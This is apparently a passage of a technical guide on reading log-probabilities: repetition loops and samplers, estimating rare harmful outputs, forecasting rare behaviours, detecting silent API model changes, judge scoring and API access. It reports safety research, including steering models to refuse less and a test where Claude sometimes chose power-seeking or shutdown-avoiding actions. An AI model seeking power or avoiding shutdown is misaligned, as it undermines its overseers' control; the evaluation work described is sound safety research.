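Response length at high temperature can therefore help distinguish the mechanisms. If a higher temperature removes the loops and makes the responses as short as the teacher's, the errors are probably small. If the responses remain much longer than the teacher's, the model probably still gives too little probability to useful steps. The OpenThinker3 students' responses were longer than QwQ's even at high temperatures. A small model may also write more for other reasons, so length alone is weak evidence.

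The artificial task also reproduced self-reinforcement. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that only looped, the trained model's probability of returning to the start rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A very small amount of looping text in the training data may therefore be enough to make loops hard to leave, even if it barely affects how often they start.

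### When the sampler removes the exit

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, take it as given that a loop has started and ask whether it can end. As long as the loop continues, every token in it is known in advance. A researcher can therefore write out many copies of the repeated span, run the model over them once with teacher forcing, and read the probability of the loop token at every position. After applying the decoding settings to these distributions, the researcher can calculate how likely the loop is to survive m more repetitions:

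P(m more repetitions) = Q(1) · Q(2) · … · Q(m),

where Q(j) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the j-th new copy.

Suppose the span has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Under pure sampling, the chance of one more copy is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the chance of ten more copies is 0.006. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, each loop token reaches the threshold by itself, so top-p removes every other token and rescales the loop token's probability to 1. The loop is then certain to continue for as long as each loop token has a raw probability of at least 0.9.

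Chen and Wang call a position locked if the loop token is the only one the sampler can pick. Top-p with p above one half locks a position exactly when the loop token's probability reaches p. (With a lower p, the loop token could reach p while another token is more probable.) Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 locks a position when the loop token is more than ten times as probable as any other token, and greedy decoding locks it whenever the loop token is the most probable. Pure sampling never locks a position, because the softmax gives every token some probability.

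A loop is inescapable only if the decoding settings exclude every alternative token at every position. Suppose that in a ten-token loop, nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.85. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps at least one alternative to the last token, so the text can leave the loop there.

A low temperature makes locks easier if the software applies it before truncation. Temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with a single rival reaches a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, if its raw odds are 9^0.7, or about 4.7 to 1. Those raw odds equal a probability of 0.823. If several tokens share the remaining probability, the lock can occur at an even lower raw probability, because a low temperature shrinks small probabilities the most. If the software truncates first, as llama.cpp (a program for running open-weight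 models) does by default, temperature does not change the threshold.

### How often loops lock

Self-reinforcement pushes probabilities toward these thresholds. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured the gap between the loop token's logit and that of its strongest rival in loops generated by GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The smallest gap in the span was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second in 71 of 73 loops. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving the loop during one cycle was close to

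exp(−gap / T).

With a gap of 5, the chance of escaping the loop is 0.7 percent at a temperature of 1 and 0.005 percent at 0.5. Halving the temperature squares this chance, so a loop that would soon end at one temperature can last for thousands of cycles at a lower one.

Chen and Wang measured the same rise in eleven post-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated English and Chinese sentences, lines of dialogue, list items and pieces of code up to 200 times. The probabilities climbed steeply over the first few repetitions, and most then kept rising slowly. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repetitions for half of the sentences to have a probability of at least 0.9 at every position.

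They then checked which of 150 spans per model stayed locked throughout the last ten repetitions measured. The table gives the lowest and highest share of such spans among the eleven models.

| Decoding settings | Lowest share locked | Highest share locked |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71% | 100% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 85% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 89% | 100% |
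| Presence penalty 1.0, then top-p 0.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Frequency penalty 0.5 over the last 64 tokens, then top-p 0.9 | 15% | 99% |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 over the last 64 tokens, then top-p 0.9 | 7% | 99% |
| Frequency penalty over the whole text, then top-p 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

The low figures for the three weaker penalties all come from Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77 percent of the spans locked.

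The researchers repeated these spans themselves, so the table doesn't show how often the models would enter a loop on their own. It also doesn't show that removing truncation would end most real loops. Chen and Wang prompted Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON, and generated 360 responses with each model. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 Qwen responses and 54 Llama responses looped until the limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, where no position can lock, 53 and 40 still did. At temperature 1, the numbers fell to 24 and 0.

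When a response is only a few thousand tokens long, a very small chance of escaping a loop has nearly the same effect as no chance. If each token in a ten-token span has a probability of 0.9999, the loop has a 90 percent chance of continuing for another hundred copies under pure sampling. Truncation removes the small chance of escape, but in such cases the loop is mostly due to the model's own distribution.

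### Why penalties can fail

Repetition penalties counteract self-reinforcement, but a presence penalty stays the same size however long the loop runs. If it subtracts 1 from the logit, a loop token needs a raw probability of about 0.961 instead of 0.9 to lock under top-p at 0.9. Penalties of 2 and 3 raise the threshold to 0.985 and 0.9945. (If the penalty also lowers the token's rivals, a lower probability may be enough.) After 200 repetitions, the typical loop token in Chen and Wang's models had a log-odds between 6 and 18. Even a log-odds of 6 is a probability of 0.9975, which is above all three thresholds, so a fixed penalty of this size usually can't unlock the loop by then.

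A frequency penalty grows with every repetition and should eventually exceed any such advantage. Suppose the loop token's log-odds level off at 10, each occurrence adds 0.5 to the penalty, and no rival token has appeared before. Top-p at 0.9 excludes every other token while the loop token's log-odds are above about 2.2, so a rival can be sampled after 16 repetitions. But software often counts only recent tokens. With a window of 64 tokens, a token that occurs once in a repeating 32-token span is counted at most twice, so its penalty never exceeds 1.

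Strong repetition penalties can also damage ordinary text, because it repeats tokens too. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty of 1.15 reduced loops in several cases and did not affect code generation. At 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. The penalty also changed a standard refusal from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus", because "that" had already appeared.

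A method called DRY avoids some of this by penalising repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents it as a replacement for the usual penalties, which either damage formatting and fluency or leave loops running. With DRY's standard settings, a token that would extend a repeated sequence of M tokens (M of at least 2) loses

0.8 · 1.75^(M−2)

from its logit. A sequence of three tokens costs 1.4 and one of ten costs about 70, which is more than enough to end an ordinary loop.

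However, DRY restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. Chen and Wang point out that this caps the penalty for text with many of these symbols. The penalty can't exceed 4.3 if the longest run without one is six tokens, or 13.1 if it is eight. In their tests, 61 percent of the locked spans with runs of six tokens stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2 percent of those with runs of eight. When six models generated text freely with DRY, all 199 loops had runs of seven tokens or fewer.

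They fixed this with a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, whatever symbols those tokens include. Of 1,800 structured responses from five models, 150 looped until the limit with DRY alone, and none did when this penalty was added.

DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Using only the new penalty restored the accuracy, and one response in 1,800 still reached the limit. When a prompt asked for repetition, such as copying a sentence eight times, both DRY versions also reduced the success rate from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. Adding a penalty to stop loops may therefore change an experiment's results in other ways.

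### Model, sampler or prompt?

A loop by itself shows only that repetition was a possible output with the given prompt and settings. The model may still have had a better continuation available, since greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token at each step. Repetition is also not always an error, because the user may have asked for it. To find the cause, a researcher can restart generation from a fixed point in the response and change the sampler, the model or the prompt while keeping the other two the same.

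Cutting the text just before the first copy tests why the loop started. After several copies, self-reinforcement has altered the distribution, so a cut there tests why the loop continued. A model that would never have started the loop might still continue it if given ten copies.

A researcher can test the sampler's role without generating new text by computing the probability that the loop continues for another copy, first from the raw probabilities and then with the decoding settings applied. If the raw probabilities give 0.60 per copy and the decoding settings raise it to 1, as in the ten-token example, the sampler is keeping the loop going. If both values are close to 1, the loop would also last a long time under pure sampling. If the loop started under greedy decoding, the researcher can sample several continuations from before the first copy to see whether the model usually repeats itself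 there or whether repetition was only the most probable next step.

To test the model, the researcher gives the same text to a stronger model, ideally the teacher, and continues it with the same settings. The researcher also runs the original model on that text several times to check that the loop recurs. If only the original model loops, the two models' distributions differ at this point in a way that affects looping. If both loop, the text so far may make repetition likely for any model, or the two models may share a fault.

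Changing the prompt can distinguish these last two cases. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B looped in 21 percent of its responses to prompts for structured output and in none of its responses to prompts for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16 and 7 percent. If asking for the same information in prose stops the loop, the format probably contributed to it. If loops occur with many unrelated prompts, the model is the more likely cause.

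More than one of these changes may stop the same loop. OpenThinker3-1.5B's loop on the letter problem did not occur when the teacher continued the text with greedy decoding, and raising the temperature also removes most of the student's loops. The loop required both the student's errors and a decoding rule that always took the most probable token. The errors are harder to fix than the decoding rule. At a temperature of 0.7, the student still found a useful idea in only 1 of 50 attempts, so changing the sampler would mostly have replaced the loop with a longer search.

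## What can log-probabilities detect that samples would miss?

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to each token of a 20-token response. The whole response has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A researcher who draws 10,000 samples has a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3 million samples for a 95 percent chance. With teacher forcing, the researcher can compute the response's probability in a single pass.

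Samples also can't distinguish a rare response from a practically impossible one. If a response never appears in 10,000 samples, its probability is likely below 3 in 10,000, but it could be one in a million or one in a trillion. Its log-probability would be −13.8 in the first case and −27.6 in the second, which are easy to tell apart.

### One string or many

A single forward pass is enough to measure an output's probability only if the researcher specifies the exact string in advance. A behaviour, such as revealing private data or giving harmful instructions, can be produced by a huge number of different strings, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

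In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for memorised text. Given a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 percent chance of continuing with the exact original under top-k sampling with k = 40. Two near-copies had probabilities of 14.8 and 6.7 percent, so the chance of reproducing the text exactly or almost word for word was at least 35.8 percent.

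The probabilities of all near-copies can't be added up one by one, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion strings differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues used beam search to find highly probable continuations, then added up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This gives a lower bound on the true probability of a near-copy and takes about as much compute as 20 samples. For some passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, but the near-copies had a combined probability of more than 85 percent.

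The method works because a memorised passage concentrates probability on a few similar continuations. Harmful advice can be worded in many more ways, so a search of this size would probably cover only a small part of their total probability.

### Forecasting the worst queries

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 queries may want to know what will happen when users send 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting this. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response shows a given behaviour. Even if every response in the test is harmless, the highest elicitation probabilities indicate how close the model came to a failure.

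The forecast extrapolates these highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that the highest scores rise in a straight line with log n. This is equivalent to

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate the line from the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these follow a Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this shape.

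Suppose −log Q(n) is 20 for the top query in 100 and 10 for the top query in 1,000. If it halves with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, it should be 5 for the top query in 10,000 and 2.5 for the top query in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are 2 in a billion, 0.0045 percent, 0.7 percent and 8 percent. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no failure, but the forecast would show that a larger deployment was risky.

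Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities in three ways:

- **Specific output:** the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass.
- **Keyword:** the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the query and the words before it. This also takes a single pass.
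- **Repeated sampling:** the share of sampled responses that contain the keyword anywhere.

The probability of a specific sentence is a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, because other sentences could reveal the same information. The keyword probability is usually much higher, but it is calculated given a particular start to the response, so it applies to an attack in which the user can write the start of the model's reply.

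They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the evaluation queries. Ordinary queries therefore largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Measured by | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Specific output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
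| Share of queries above a threshold | Keyword | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one target output | Specific output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The first row covers forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000, with two Claude models and their base models. An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by much more. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, and the baseline did so 72 percent of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

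The range in the second row covers evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. The tail method improved with more queries, while the baseline got worse. The third row combines the risks of many queries, which can add up even when each is small. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

The method also did better than the baseline in a test without attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different system prompts. The method's average error in estimating the share of system prompts that made the model choose the bad action was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline.

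A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries. The highest probabilities often followed the expected line, and the forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to fixed sentences.

The forecasts are sensitive to chance because they depend on only ten queries. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the evaluation set. The tested deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

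### Estimating the probability of a behaviour

When a behaviour has too many possible wordings to list, sampling can still work if the researcher makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for it. This is importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to harmful responses. They altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled responses from the altered model, and had a judge model mark the harmful ones. The estimate for the original model is

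P(harmful) ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(y) · p(y)/q(y),

where k is the number of responses, h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of response y under the original and altered models. Log-probabilities supply both. If 20 percent of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each is 200 times as probable as under the original model, the estimate is 0.2/200, or 0.1 percent.

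The altered model must stay fairly close to the original, or a few responses get very large weights and the estimate becomes noisy. Angell and colleagues limited this partly by using the altered model only for the first tokens of a response and the original for the rest. Their method gave estimates that matched those from brute-force sampling, but it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

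They also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the risk. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million, but the highest estimate among 25 rewordings was 19 percent. A low estimate for a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

The judge's mistakes limit how small a probability this method can measure. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, the estimate can't fall much below 1 in 10,000, however rare the behaviour is. The brute-force checks used 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

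*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as power sampling does, to move step by step toward responses with an unusual property. Its tests measured the readability of stories from a small model rather than safety failures.

### When the rare thing is the input

A model can also fail on only a tiny share of inputs. Log-probabilities for one input don't give that share, because the randomness is in which input the model receives. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. They generated random inputs for models with one to four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They had used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation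 method had a budget of 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no input that made the token the top choice.

One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. The other extrapolated from the network's activations. Its best version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones with little extra computation, but it assumes the two parts vary independently.

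Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests. But it must find an input that triggers the output, which may be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where no practical search can find an input with a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate because all hashes are about equally likely.

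Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the importance-sampling methods often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

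Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 1 in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight probabilities of 1 in 10. At each step, the algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their errors varied more between tokens. Recombination still scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, so the choice depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse. These results all concern single tokens and very small models.

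### Detecting silent changes to a model

Companies that offer models through an API sometimes change them without telling users. A small change may alter few sampled responses but slightly shift many probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor models for such changes cheaply by sending the prompt "x", requesting one token of output, and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

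The readings fluctuate between identical requests, so a single difference doesn't prove a change. The researchers therefore collect several readings from each period, typically ten, and average the log-probability of each token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

S = (1/m) · Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|,

where m is the number of tokens and a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the averages for token i. If one token's average moves from −2.10 to −2.45 and another's from −3.00 to −3.05, S is 0.20.

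A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce such a difference. It pools the 20 readings, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of ten, and recomputes S each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give a value of 0.20 or more, the model has probably changed. The first token's probability fell from 12.2 to 8.6 percent, and a researcher using only sampled tokens would need roughly 1,100 samples from each period, rather than ten readings, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

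To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They compared the method with two others that use only the generated text. One tracks accuracy on 100 algebra questions, and the other compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The AUROC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one.

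| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The difference in cost is clearer than the difference between the first two AUROCs, whose confidence intervals overlap widely. But log-probabilities were far more sensitive to some changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed about 6 percent to be removed and the comparison of responses needed half.

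The researchers then monitored 189 API endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, every hour for more than four months. The endpoints came from 10 providers. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. Two of the providers the researchers contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details.

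The method can't show what changed. New hardware could have the same effect as new weights. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change to the tokenizer. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the prompt "x" and sending it to the old model.

### Detecting changes without log-probabilities

Many APIs return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can make one of these tokens far more likely than the other. At a temperature of 0.001, for example, a gap of 0.01 between their logits changes even odds to about 22,000 to 1.

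To find border inputs, the researchers send very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these prompts 50 times as a reference and later compare a few new samples with it. If a prompt's output is split evenly between two tokens, three new samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. They therefore use five prompts, since the chance that all five give three identical tokens is only about 1 in 1,000.

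On a larger set of altered models, this text-only method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, and log-probability tracking did slightly better. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

The researchers found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected 8 lasting changes. One matched a provider's public announcement that it had redirected requests to a different model. Samples can therefore also reveal very small changes, but only on prompts chosen so that a small change in probability alters the output.

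### Reading a judge's rating as a distribution

Researchers often use one language model, called a judge, to rate another model's responses. Suppose the judge rates two responses on a scale from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Response | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |

Greedy decoding gives both responses a 4, but the judge's distribution favours A. The weighted mean keeps this information:

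score = Σ s · P(s) / Σ P(s),

where the sums run over the possible ratings s. G-Eval, a method from 2023, uses this formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that discarding the rest of the distribution is a main reason why judges' ratings disagree with their direct comparisons of the same responses.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the probability-weighted mean rating with the most likely rating, using four LLM judges and pairs of responses that people had already compared. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges rated responses separately from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

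Many of the gains came from pairs whose most likely ratings were tied. These ties made up 17 percent of GPT-4o's pairs and 35 percent of Llama's, and the mean picked the better response in 72 and 69 percent of them, respectively. But the mean can't help when the judge's probabilities don't favor either response. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, Llama scored 58.0 percent with the most likely rating and 58.8 percent with the mean.

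Asking the judge to reason in writing before rating often makes the mean less useful, because it narrows the distribution of ratings. With reasoning, Llama's accuracy was 69.6 percent for the most likely rating and 72.7 percent for the mean, both lower than without reasoning. However, reasoning helped smaller judges when they had to name the better of two responses directly.

The formula can also give a misleading number. As with answer letters, the mean is not very informative if the judge would rarely start its reply with a rating. Some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0", so on a scale up to 10 the probability of "1" includes replies of 10. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 gets the same mean as one that is certain of 3, so researchers should check the spread as well.

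The choice of rating scale also matters. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that weighted scores usually did better than a single decoded rating, but no range of scores was consistently best across judges and datasets.

If an API doesn't return log-probabilities, researchers can average repeated ratings instead. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) uses about 100 samples for each rating. Averaging 100 samples for response A would give a standard error of 0.06, small enough to separate it from B, but would require 100 times as many ratings.

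## How exact are the readings, and which models still provide them?

Two identical requests to the same model can return slightly different log-probabilities. The differences are usually too small to affect a reading, but at temperature 0 they can change a whole response. Misunderstanding what the numbers cover causes larger errors. With closed models, access is now often a bigger obstacle than accuracy, because many leading ones return no log-probabilities and some also reject temperature changes.

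### Why temperature 0 is not repeatable

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds many values for every token, so a different order slightly changes the logits.

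According to Thinking Machines, an AI company, the order of addition changes with the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches because this is faster. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control. Many people instead blame graphics processors, which run many calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines argues that this doesn't happen when a language model generates text. Its researchers repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time.

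To measure the effect, the researchers sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens of output each time. They got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 outputs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common complete response occurred only 78 times, so the 992 must have diverged many more times after that.

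Rounding can change a greedy choice only where the top two tokens are almost tied, as they are for border inputs. Suppose two tokens share all the probability and their logits differ by 0.001, so their probabilities are 50.025 and 49.975 percent. A numerical change that reverses this difference moves each probability by only 0.05 percentage points, but it switches the greedy choice to the other token. The probabilities at such a position are therefore a much more stable record than the greedy response.

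The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention), and all 1,000 responses were then identical. The repeatable version is slower. On one graphics processor, Qwen3-8B produced 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to code that is not yet optimised. Even with the fix, a different processor or software version may give different values.

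Similar differences appear when one program generates a text and another scores it. In one of Thinking Machines' reinforcement-learning runs, the KL divergence between the generating program's log-probabilities and the training program's stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. Without a correction for the mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. When the two programs produced identical log-probabilities, training went smoothly. A researcher who generates text in vLLM and scores it in another program should expect small discrepancies.

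Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found that temperature 0 did not make a closed model consistent either. They asked models to count identical items in longer and longer lists and estimated the length beyond which each model usually miscounts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times at temperature 0 with the same lists. The five replies were all right or all wrong at 83 percent of the lengths, compared with the 87 percent expected from independent random draws with the same accuracy. The estimated limit ranged from 370 to 424 items, a wider spread relative to the model's limit than in any of the nine models retested without temperature control. This is only one model, tested near its limit, where small differences are most likely to change the answer.

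Log-probabilities from an API vary too, so Chauvin and colleagues averaged several readings when they tested for model changes. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging k readings divides the noise by the square root of k, so averaging four halves it.

### What the numbers leave out

Most APIs that return log-probabilities list only the most likely tokens. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that the cloud services Fireworks and Azure listed 5 tokens, xAI listed 8, and other providers listed 20. A missing token's probability could be anywhere from almost zero to that of the lowest token on the list, so it is a mistake to treat the token as impossible. Chauvin and colleagues assign each missing token the lowest listed value, which is the highest it could have.

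Missing tokens also affect entropy. If the 20 listed tokens add up to 0.9 and the least likely has a probability of 0.01, the remaining 0.1 adds at least 0.46 to the entropy (if ten tokens have 0.01 each) and as much as 1.38 (if 100,000 tokens share it equally). Leaving out that amount can make a model look much more certain than it is. Some scores also need a longer list. Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence, for example, uses the top 100 tokens, so an API that lists 20 can't supply it exactly.

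Some software reports the values after it applies temperature and penalties, as in Hugging Face's "scores". Lowering the temperature then makes the model appear more certain, although the network has not changed. A researcher can check for this by comparing two candidate tokens at the same position at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 at temperature 1, their log-probabilities are 0.69 apart. If the gap doubles to 1.39 at the lower temperature, the reported values include the setting, and multiplying the gap by the temperature recovers the original. This correction doesn't work for penalties, which change only some tokens, so it is safer to switch them off.

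Interfaces also hide some tokens, usually including the end-of-turn token that ends a chat model's reply. As with Ansari's random numbers, a researcher has to include the ending to get the probability of a complete reply. If a model starts with "Yes" with a probability of 0.8 and then ends the reply there with a probability of 0.3, the complete reply "Yes" has a probability of 0.24.

More special tokens come from the chat template, which turns a conversation into a single text and marks who wrote each part. Without it, a post-trained model receives text unlike the conversations it learned from, and the researcher may attribute the effect of the format to the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply, so putting a supplied answer in the wrong place causes a similar error. Some templates also insert the current date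 or a default instruction, so the same question can produce different input on different days.

Tokenisation matters most when a researcher scores supplied text. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so the last token of "Tomorrow will be sunny" is "sunny" with a space in front. If the researcher's prompt ends with a space, the next token has to be "sunny" without one. Training text rarely contains a separate space token followed by "sunny", so the word may get a very low probability even if the model would give it a high one without the trailing space.

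A model can also split a word into unusual tokens, such as "sun" followed by "ny". If the researcher saves only the text and tokenizes it again later, the tokenizer will produce the single token "sunny", whose log-probability is not that of the two tokens the model generated. Saving the original tokens avoids this.

### Access as of late 2026

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues surveyed endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities. These included all available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. In 2026, Dai and Fan found that 33 of 205 models had no temperature control, 27 of them from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Google. Another 25 did not accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws so that researchers can repeat them.

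| Models | Temperature and truncation | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Not supported |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported with reasoning on | Not supported with reasoning on |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Default values only | No option in the migration guides |
| Google: Gemini 3 models | Ignored by Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | No longer returned |
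| xAI models (as of 2025) | Not covered by the 2025 survey | Top 8 tokens |
| Open-weight models on one's own computer | Any | Whole distribution |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting.

Even with reasoning off, log-probabilities may be only partly available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They received the log-probability of each generated token, but for most models, requests for two or more alternative tokens failed with a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Without the alternatives, a researcher can compute the probability of a response but can't see where it might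 have branched.

Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit these settings. Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 also reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply, so a researcher can't cut a response at a chosen token and generate new continuations from there.

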